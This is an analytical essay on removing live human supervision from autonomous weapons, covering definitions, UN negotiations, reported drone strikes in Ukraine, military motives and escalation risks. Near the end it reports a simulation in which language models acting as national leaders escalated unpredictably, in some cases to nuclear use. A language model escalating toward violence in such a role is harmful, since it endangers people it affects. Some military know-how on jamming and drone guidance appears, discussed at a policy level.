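# Removing human supervision from weapon systems: the obstacles and the uncertainty facing decision-makers

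## What human supervision of a weapon is, and what removing it means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further human intervention. Older weapons that fit this definition include landmines and the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer examples are cheap drones with software that recognises objects in camera images. In 2026, reports from the war in Ukraine described two occasions when such drones killed people while disconnected from any operator.

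Human supervision of a weapon means that the weapon can strike by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it in time. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly in meetings under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Much of that argument is about whether armed forces may ever use such weapons without a supervisor, and it is hard to follow without knowing what the supervisor does and when.

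### One attack, from choosing the target to checking the damage

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar somewhere in a valley. It has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Before the launch, officers decide that the radar is worth attacking, study maps and recent pictures, and note a village at the northern end. Somebody enters where the munition should search, for how long, and what a radar looks like to its sensors, and somebody launches it. The munition flies to the valley, and after twenty minutes its software reports a match. The match may be the radar, the radar with a farmer walking past, or a lorry with a satellite dish. The munition dives, and later somebody tries to find out what it hit.

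People can exercise control over this attack beforehand, while it is under way, and afterwards.

The most useful list of controls is in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Many of the controls limit the weapon itself. Its designers and users can restrict the type of target and narrow the target profile (the set of heat, weight, speed, radio or image features that triggers an attack) as far as possible. They can enter a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, confine the weapon to a small area and a short time, limit the number and type of munitions, and add a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries. Other measures control the surroundings, through an exclusion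 zone for civilian ships and aircraft, or fences and warning signs on land. The rest include training a person and connecting them to the weapon while it operates, so that they can follow events, intervene and switch it off. The CCW's expert group similarly concluded in 2023 that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of such weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

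Limits set beforehand depend on a forecast of the conditions in which the weapon will strike. A target profile describes what a thing looks like or emits, but its protection under international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, can change with what people do. For example, a soldier may surrender, or a lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry wounded men at noon. The forecast becomes less reliable the longer the munition searches and the more ground it covers. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use, which let users judge the particular attack.

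Human approval, human supervision and unsupervised engagement differ in what happens between the match and the dive. Under human approval (the human is "in the loop"), the munition sends back its picture and cannot strike until a person authorises that strike. Under human supervision ("on the loop"), it dives by itself unless the person watching calls it off. In an unsupervised engagement ("out of the loop"), it dives and nobody can watch and stop it.

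These labels describe how engineers have set up the weapon, but a person may have less control in practice. Boulanin and colleagues borrow a finer scale from Daniele Amoroso and co-authors. At one end, people deliberate about a target before starting any attack. Further along, the weapon lists targets for them to choose from, or selects one that they must approve. At the other end, the weapon selects and attacks a target unless they veto the attack. An officer who approves every target on the screen without thinking has only formal control, and Boulanin and colleagues say that a weapon used this way could in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

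Supervision has the same weakness, and it also depends on time. A supervisor must understand the situation, have a working link to the weapon, and have enough time to act. The delay between a command and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a veto that arrives after the explosion has no effect. Writers therefore disagree about how to classify the fastest weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places sentry guns, the United States Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop because humans react so much more slowly than the machines, even though a person can switch each of them off. Under the definitions above, a sailor who can switch off a Phalanx supervises it only if there is time to stop it before it fires at the wrong aircraft.

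It also takes people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed a formula for the number of humans that safe operation requires:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_v is the number of vehicles, N_p is the number of payloads they carry, and the 1 is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people. Ten such drones would need twenty-one if the formula is taken literally. The exact figure is unreliable for a swarm, but it shows why one bored operator in front of ten screens is a poor example of supervision.

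In the review after an attack, staff compare the damage with the plan, look for civilian casualties, and change the settings, training or rules before the next attack. Review cannot save anyone the weapon has already hit, but if records survive, it lets the army learn and investigators establish what happened. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a weapon operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Removing human supervision during an attack can therefore also weaken the review afterwards.

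### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and remote control

A weapon can be autonomous without using AI, though people often use "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" as if they meant the same thing. A landmine, for example, contains no computer. A soldier buries it, and it explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps years later. The mine is autonomous in the sense that matters here because no human chooses the victim or the moment of the attack.

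When a ship's missile defence is set to automatic, radar measures the direction and speed of an approaching object, and the system fires if these match its criteria. Crews accept this because several missiles may arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Boulanin and colleagues argue that in such cases, tighter limits on the targets and the surroundings have to make up for weak human supervision. Such limits are relatively easy to apply on the open sea, with an exclusion zone around the ship.

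Artificial intelligence without autonomy is just as common. In an AI-assisted attack under human approval, software may scan hours of drone footage and mark what looks like a tank, and an officer then studies the picture and decides whether to attack. A remotely controlled weapon, which a person steers and whose target that person picks from a distance, can use any amount of such software.

Depending on a setting, the loitering munition in the valley either waits for a person's approval before it attacks or searches for a target and dives on its own. The airframe and warhead are the same in both modes, and a software update may be enough to switch between them. "Autonomous" therefore describes a weapon in a particular mode of use, and an inspector who examines the hardware may not be able to tell which mode its owner intends to use.

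A drone that loses its radio link after a person has chosen the target is the most awkward case. A pilot sees a particular vehicle on the screen and marks it, the software locks on, jamming cuts the signal, and the drone flies the last stretch alone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this kind of terminal lock was until recently the only use of machine vision at scale in the war in Ukraine. The drone is not an autonomous weapon under most definitions, because a person selected the target. Yet nobody can call it off if a child runs up to the vehicle. The same is true of an artillery shell in flight, which nobody calls autonomous. The drone differs from the munition searching the valley because a person looked at this target a few seconds earlier and decided to strike it.

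"Full removal" of human supervision means removing live supervision between activation and strike. People still build the weapon, accept its test results, order the mission and launch the weapon. The user activates it with a description of the target and a set of limits but, as Boulanin and colleagues put it, does not know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will apply force.

How much that matters depends on what the weapon targets, and on where and how long it searches. A description of the target is nearly as good as a choice of target for a weapon that searches an empty patch of sea for five minutes and reacts only to missiles, but it is far from equivalent for one that looks for armed men in a town all afternoon. Boulanin and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think armed forces might do without live supervision in some narrow circumstances when the targets are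 objects, but that weapons aimed at people are likely to need a person on or in the loop in all circumstances. They also advise planners to expect an enemy to jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor, so a weapon that depends on supervision for its safety needs other limits for when supervision fails.

### Whose definition, and which weapons it covers

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. The disagreement matters in practice because a rule binds only the weapons that its definition covers.

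The United States defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, group this definition with the ICRC's, which is also based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. They point out that both cover equipment that armies have owned for decades, including missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and landmines. Read strictly, the wording would also cover combat dogs and a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda.

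Britain's defence ministry once took the opposite course, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It then stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. None of the weapons described above would count as autonomous under that definition, which Britain has since replaced. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the strict definition served a political aim. They also object to scholarly definitions that require a weapon to alter its own internal rules while in use, because no army could test such a weapon properly. Any weapon that met the definition would therefore be unlawful from the start, which would settle the debate by definition.

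The CCW's expert group disagrees over which verbs should define the weapons it covers. In 2025 its chair proposed to cover weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Reaching Critical Will) records that the word "identify" became one of the most disputed points of the session. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), restored "identify". If a weapon must identify, select and engage a target to be covered, each extra verb gives a government another ground for arguing that its own weapon is not. The chair also replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Reaching Critical Will).

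The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128. The agreed wording covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by its operator. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still very broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people.

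| Weapon and setting | What fixes the particular target | Can a person stop it once active? | Wide definition (United States, ICRC) | CCW wording of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Whoever or whatever sets it off | No | Counts | Arguable: a pressure plate hardly "identifies" anything |
| Ship's missile defence on automatic | Radar and fixed rules | Yes, given enough seconds | Counts | Arguable: it aims at missiles, but debris can kill |
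| Loitering munition that searches and strikes alone | Sensors and software | Only with a working link | Counts | Counts if its strike can kill |
| Loitering munition that waits for approval | A person, from what the software offers | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
| Drone that loses its link after a person has chosen the target | A person | No | Does not count | Does not count |

A separate dispute is over what standard the humans must meet. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which means enough human understanding of, and influence over, each use of force for it to count as a human decision. The requirement set out by Boulanin and colleagues gives a fair idea of what this would involve, though they do not adopt the word "meaningful". The user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent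 in the specific attack.

United States policy requires less. Its directive on autonomous weapons says designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve or watch every strike. The directive also requires a senior review for some of these weapons. A commander may meet the standard by judging the target type, area and time limit before launch. Small Wars Journal notes that "appropriate" remains ambiguous, especially where the enemy is jamming. The phrase under discussion in Geneva in 2026, which ThePrint gives as "context appropriate human judgment and control", combines the terms used by both camps without settling their disagreement. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate states that the text's references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control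 at every phase of a weapon's use.

### What has already happened

Reports of unsupervised killing go back at least to 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had been working in that mode, or that anyone had died in such an attack, and specialists have disputed the episode ever since.

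The account from the Bakhmut area is more explicit. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Ten quadcopters went to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones flew over the area later, and from what these showed, the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

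All of this comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who says that his present company took no part in the test but that he has first-hand information, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, presents it as a weapons producer's claim. Nobody watched the strikes, so the deaths were inferred from bodies and wreckage in a heavily contested place where other weapons were also killing people. A drone maker also has reasons to advertise what drones can do. But Kokhanovskyy was describing a practice that Ukraine's own rules forbid, at an event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, which would be an odd thing to invent, though officials at the same event said that the government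 was discussing with companies whether to relax those rules. The test probably took place, but its results are much less certain.

The Zaporizhzhia strike left physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a small model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, and Meduza explains why Ukrainian experts and officials concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could examine the stored terrain images it could use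 to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it could recognise and attack. According to their reconstruction, the operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left it to find its final target there, probably propane tanks.

Most of this information comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its module. This identifies the hardware but does not show what the software did. Still, the missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio. They do not rule out a fibre-optic cable, which operators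 on both sides use to steer other drones in this war, although Meduza's list of findings does not include one. The claim that the drone would have selected a tank by itself depends on the Ukrainian reading of the code.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is hard to accept if landmines count as autonomous weapons.

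The machine also did not choose these three people. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of the petrol station, without reaching its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and the victims did not even belong to that category. They died because the drone flew badly near where they were sheltering, at a time when, if the Ukrainian experts are right, nobody was in a position to see them or turn it away.

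## What armed forces would gain and lose

Armed forces want autonomy in weapons because of enemy jamming, the speed of some attacks, the limit on how many drones one person can watch, the safety of their own soldiers, and the fear that rivals will have it first. Some of these reasons justify only letting software fly the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, while others would justify letting the weapon choose the target with nobody able to stop it. The two are easy to confuse. For instance, the often-quoted hit rates from Ukraine are evidence about automatic steering, but hardly any evidence about automatic choice of targets.

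### Jamming

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching the picture from its camera. Enemy troops can jam that link by transmitting noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target and cut the link during the drone's final approach. More powerful equipment disrupts links across much larger areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones.

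Automatic terminal guidance gets a drone past portable jammers because the software needs no radio link once the pilot has marked a target. In combat, the software could recognise and lock on to targets from about a kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's 300-metre range. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that kilometre in 36 seconds, so the time without a supervisor is short. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100.

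Autonomous navigation appears to raise drones' hit rates substantially. According to CSIS, drones with it hit their targets around 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with around 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. The figures are estimates by people who use, buy or sell the equipment, and they describe the war up to about the end of 2024. They do not come from a test in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without autonomous navigation.

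The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. The module therefore helps a novice far more than an expert. CSIS also reports that crews with the new guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, since it roughly matches the hit rates: a weapon that succeeds one time in eight needs eight attempts on average. A "hit" means that the drone struck somewhere within a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

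UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that in 2026 interceptors, the drones that hunt other drones, have a success rate "as high as 95%" with AI assistance and account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The 95% figure reflects the best results, not the average, and there is no success rate without the software for comparison. Pilots' accounts vary. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one pilot told Reuters there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit what looked like a tank some 20 kilometres away without the guidance.

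In nearly all these cases a person picked the target, so the figures do not measure how often software searching by itself would attack the right thing. A strike on the wrong van might well be counted as a success if the drone hit the van it was aimed at.

The more powerful jammers raise a harder problem, because they may cut the link before any target comes into view. That hardly matters if the target is a refinery, because planners choose the building in advance, though nobody may be watching when the drone reaches it. One Ukrainian operator described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. According to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), such a drone navigates by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images, then switches from manual to autonomous control for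 the final approach.

Operators cannot choose a supply lorry 100 kilometres behind the front as a target in advance, because they don't know which lorries will be on the road. If jamming has cut the link when the drone arrives, either the software chooses a target or the drone returns with its warhead. This is the one case in which jamming is an argument for removing supervision. It matters because such lorries have become a main target of Ukrainian drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range, fixed-wing ones, and writes that the longer-range drones have been striking Russian convoys relentlessly since the spring.

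Even where jamming is heavy, armies have other ways to keep a link to their drones. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, but they can fly only as far as the cable reaches. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade who had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and bad at following vehicles over rough ground, and expected fibre-optic drones to spread instead. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft made by the American company Shield AI, passed a test against seven powerful jammers at once. How often jamming forces an army to choose between an unsupervised strike and no strike depends partly on how much it is prepared to spend on a better link.

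### Speed, numbers and soldiers' lives

Speed is a good reason to remove the supervisor in a few cases. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, says the promise of completing an attack at machine speed is arguably the main motive behind weapon autonomy. When several missiles are approaching a ship, even the short delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response may be too long. Sauer, a political scientist who wants a binding rule on human control, accepts autonomous fire against incoming munitions because it protects soldiers and raises no humanitarian concern.

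The same logic could extend to the trenches, where The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a position, watch the sky and launch themselves at approaching attack drones. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry currently requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. If crews follow that rule, they achieved the 95 per cent with a person verifying targets, so many incoming drones must be slow enough for someone to check.

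An attacker usually has more time than a defender. A crew that has found a parked radar, for example, can spend a minute looking at it. Signal delays of two or three seconds make it hard to hit a moving car, but terminal guidance solves that problem once the pilot has chosen the car. The difficult case is a duel between two armed machines, in which the faster one survives. Sauer would still require a person to trigger every shell from an AI-assisted tank gun in a city. A crew that followed this rule would sometimes lose to one that did not, and a government that adopts it should admit that some of its soldiers may die as a result.

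One argument for removing human supervision is that a single operator cannot watch hundreds of drones. Under Murphy and Burke's staffing formula, a hundred drones with one payload each would need 201 people, which an army short of soldiers will not provide. The benefits of using many drones depend on the place and the weapon. The War Zone's *Massive drone swarm over strait decisive in Taiwan conflict wargames* draws on wargames of a conflict with China, including a 2020 US Air Force game with an imagined swarm of small drones. Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, found that long-range underwater drones would be useful in a Taiwan conflict but not decisive, and would be vulnerable in the strait's shallow water.

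Neither result shows that the drones must choose their own targets. Software can keep a swarm in formation and divide up the work while an officer spends a few minutes approving a list of forty ships, though the officer could not check forty lorries on forty roads at once. It is doubtful that armies already face so many simultaneous decisions. A defence source said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made loitering munition, in three months of 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day across a very large army, few enough for crews to approve each strike if they have a picture to look at, but the communication links needed to send pictures from these weapons are in short supply.

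Saving soldiers' lives is the argument with the most obvious moral appeal, but it gives the least support to removing supervision, because remote control can already take infantry out of danger. Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia, wants to take them out of direct combat altogether. In December 2024, its forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines. According to CSIS, people steered all of them from a distance. The operators remained at risk, since the enemy hunts drone crews and radio signals can reveal their location. A weapon that needs no link would make its crew safer by letting them launch it and leave, but this gain is much smaller than that of keeping a platoon out of an assault.

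### What a commander gives up

Suppose the brigade from the earlier example has launched its munition into the valley without a link. Ten minutes later it learns that its own scouts have gone in from the other side, or that the government has agreed to a truce from noon. A link would let somebody turn the munition round, but without one the brigade can only wait for it to find something or run out of time. A short time limit reduces the danger but also the area the munition can search, and searching was the reason for sending it.

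Friendly fire is the most immediate risk. CSIS describes a Ukrainian software package that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, but these categories do not show which side a target belongs to. UNITED24 Media quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones in the Chasiv Yar test, "Everything it sees will be killed." A commander who sends such drones has to keep friendly troops out of the search area for as long as they fly. That is tolerable deep in the enemy's rear but much less so at the front, where units move without telling each other and cannot even coordinate their jammers. Supervision does not eliminate the risk. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft despite having human crews.

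An enemy cannot jam the radio link of a weapon that has none, but it can still deceive the cameras and receivers on which the weapon then depends entirely, and no operator is there to notice. Sauer recalls that in 2011 Iran seems to have captured an American drone by feeding it false satellite-positioning signals while it was navigating by itself.

Officers may also lose the skill of command. Paddy Walker, an associate fellow at the British defence institute RUSI, considers in *Leadership Challenges from the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* how unsupervised engagements might degrade "the commander's craft". The worry is plausible because officers learn to judge a fight by watching fights, stepping in and sometimes being wrong, and they get less practice if the fighting happens out of sight. Ukrainian crews can now learn to use autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.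 The army counts this as a benefit, and it is one while the army needs operators quickly, but someone with half an hour's training has little to fall back on when the software fails. The loss of command skill is so far a forecast, without measurements to support it.

### Walker's case that unsupervised weapons are impractical

In the doctoral thesis *War Without Oversight*, Walker (2019) examined whether removing supervision from lethal engagements is practically and technically feasible. Most critics of autonomous weapons assume that the weapons will work and object to them anyway. The thesis describes a machine made of many routines for sensing, learning, setting goals and weighing them, which depend on one another so closely that a compromise in one affects the rest. Walker concluded that the law should require meaningful human control in every violent engagement.

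A book of the same name followed in 2025. Hamilton and Wood summarise its argument in *Book Review*, written for the Australian Army's research centre. A weapon that fights without oversight would have to understand what the things around it mean, not just match their shapes. Such a weapon would be so complex to build that an army could not field it without bad results, breaches of the law and unacceptable risk. No single set of rules for its deployment could account for the uncertainty of a battlefield. Enemies would also develop countermeasures, and commanders would hesitate to trust an unproven system. Walker therefore judges "truly unsupervised" weapons neither practical nor feasible.

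Hamilton and Wood respect Walker's book but find much wrong with it. Its definition of an autonomous weapon shifts, so readers cannot always tell which weapons an argument covers, and it uses "supervision" and "oversight" interchangeably without defining either. It concentrates on the most advanced and speculative machines, while armies are adding narrow functions one at a time. Walker assumes that an autonomous weapon decides to kill. Many practitioners would reply that the commander decides, by sending out a system whose range of behaviour its developers and trainers have already accepted. The reviewers also complain that Walker does not explain how to put meaningful human control into practice.

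The argument looked sound in mid-2025, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But a year later Ukraine was firing thousands of Hornets, drones whose optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to Rozouvan's source. George Barros of the Institute told France 24 that the drone can "independently select its target" (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*).

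A drone's crew may not let it select targets, even if it can. Neither account establishes how many of the 10,000 Hornets struck a target that no person had approved, and "AI targeting" could mean that the software suggested a lorry as a target and a pilot approved it. A Russian security source, quoted by the state agency Tass, said that most of the Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes, but that operators still actively control some of them, those sent against the most valuable targets. If that is right, Ukraine keeps people in control where a mistake would harm it most, which lends Walker some support.

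The two strikes that most clearly lacked a human supervisor are also weak evidence that unsupervised weapons are effective. The strike at Chasiv Yar reportedly achieved little, and the one at Zaporizhzhia missed its target.

Walker is probably wrong if "not feasible" means that no army will find such weapons worth using. A drone that hunts lorries on a road in the enemy's rear needs little ability to interpret its surroundings. There are few friendly troops to hit, and the army can tolerate losing the drones that miss. Walker's argument still supports a narrower claim, that nobody can field an unsupervised weapon for general use without accepting more mistakes, more legal risk and less control than a careful army would. Armies in a desperate war may accept these drawbacks and use the weapons anyway.

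### How two automated forces could start a war

In one possible scenario, two fleets of armed, uncrewed boats are patrolling the same strait during a crisis, and both governments have set their boats to return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor makes one boat swerve straight toward a boat of the other fleet, whose software classes this as an attack and fires. The first fleet's boats share data, so they all register the shot, and three of them fire back. The second fleet responds in the same way. All this may take less than a minute. An admiral on each side then has records that seem to prove the enemy attacked, although only one boat malfunctioned and the others operated as programmed.

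Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer set out this danger in the journal Survival in 2017, and Sauer restates it in his later article. Part of the argument is that accidents could happen because each side can test its own software but not how it will interact with the enemy's, which is kept secret. Sauer compares this with high-frequency trading, in which rival firms' programs have reacted to one another and caused "flash crashes" before people could step in. Two hostile navies have no equivalent of the regulators who can limit the damage on a stock exchange.

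Altmann wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". If an enemy could destroy a fleet within minutes, a government that waits to confirm that an attack is real may lose the fleet. This gives it a reason to set its own weapons to respond faster, which gives the other government the same reason. Human delay gives leaders time to discover a mistake, although the argument from speed treats it as a weakness. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missile launches to be false, partly on a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system.

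A reasonable counterargument is that escalation depends on the settings governments choose, and that a cautious setting might make autonomous forces less likely to escalate than crewed ones. An uncrewed boat can wait to be hit before it fires, because no crew is aboard. Its owner could also set it to hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened sailor would shoot. People also start wars by mistake when no software is involved.

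RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study whether leaders would keep to cautious settings in a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, sets the game in a future where China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

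The players switched their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, much as a government might once have put its bombers on alert. In one case this led to unintended escalation when, as Sauer quotes the study, systems in autonomous mode "reacted with force to an unanticipated situation". The players loosened their settings at the worst moment, which is a reason to doubt that forces would keep cautious settings in place. The team had also wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. Wong recalls that the game changed once the first people died in it.

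RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding the signals an opponent sends to calm things down. It is also uncertain what an attack on a machine means. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, and the two governments disagreed about its legal status. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the case to show how unclear the thresholds for escalation are, and adds that leaders may be more willing to escalate deliberately when none of their own people are at risk.

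A single game of this kind can reveal a path to war that planners had not thought of, but not how likely that path is. The players know that nobody will really die, the game's designers or referees decide how the simulated weapons react, and another group might have acted differently. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games. An article in War on the Rocks calls for games built like experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical tests, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote".

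CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in early 2023, which varied what players believed about a rival great power's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they generally tried to combine several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This is better evidence than the RAND game on how leaders respond to a rival's AI in general. It has little bearing on the boats in the strait, where the trouble starts before any leader responds.

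Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI describes a simulated wargame in which five language models acted as national leaders. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that behaved worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. AI companies have long since replaced these models, and a chatbot's behaviour as a head of state is weak evidence of how fire-control software on a boat would behave.

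Supervising each weapon would not remove all the danger. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional history of a two-hour "flash war" between the United States and China, in which both sides believe they are acting in self-defence and leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange. Neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but it illustrates a real gap in the case for supervisors. They may approve each shot and still be rushed by warnings and recommendations that arrive too fast for anyone to question.

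### The argument from rivals

"If we do not do it, they will" is probably the most persuasive argument for removing supervision, and it would apply even to a government that dislikes every other argument. It assumes that a force without supervisors will beat a force with them often enough to matter. This is plausible for missile defence, for fights between machines and for hunting lorries beyond radio range. For most other tasks, the evidence from Ukraine shows only that automatic steering gives an advantage, and an army can use automatic steering while a person still picks the target.

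The evidence is fairly strong that rivals will remove supervision whatever anyone else does. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Sauer sees little willingness to show restraint in Washington, Beijing or Moscow. States expect a great deal from autonomy, unlike blinding lasers, which they gave up easily because they never expected much from them. Much of the technology is software, which anyone can copy or steal at almost no cost.

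A state does not have to answer such weapons with the same kind of weapon, although the argument assumes that it does. A country that faces unsupervised drones needs interceptors, decoys and hardened vehicles, and a person can supervise most of these. It may also want to develop and test an unsupervised mode without using it. That is a sensible precaution, although the RAND players showed that leaders who hold such a mode in reserve might turn it on in a crisis.

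The last premise is that defeat would be worse than anything the weapons might do. This is hard to dispute for a country fighting for its existence. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing such a threat "will use whatever means possible". The premise is less convincing for a great power at peace, whose greatest danger may be a war that nobody meant to start.

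The case for mutual restraint depends on what each state would gain by removing its human supervisors. If each of two states would do better by removing them whatever the other did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both remove their supervisors and end up worse off than if both had kept them. Promises will not help, because each state gains by cheating and inspectors would struggle to catch it. But if accidental escalation is so dangerous that each state prefers to keep its supervisors as long as the other does, neither gains by cheating. Each would then remove them only out of fear that the other was about to, and reassurance may be enough to prevent that.

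Sauer believes that the great powers are in the second position. Any lead would be brief because the technology spreads, and cheap swarms would then threaten their own expensive forces, so he thinks restraint is in their interest. He may be right, but his claim depends on how large the risk of escalation is, and the evidence for that consists of scenarios, an analogy with stock markets and a few games. The claim also fits some states much better than others. The argument from rivals is strongest for Ukraine and Russia, which are already at war and cannot avoid one by holding back. It is much weaker for the United States and China, which could still avoid a war with each other.

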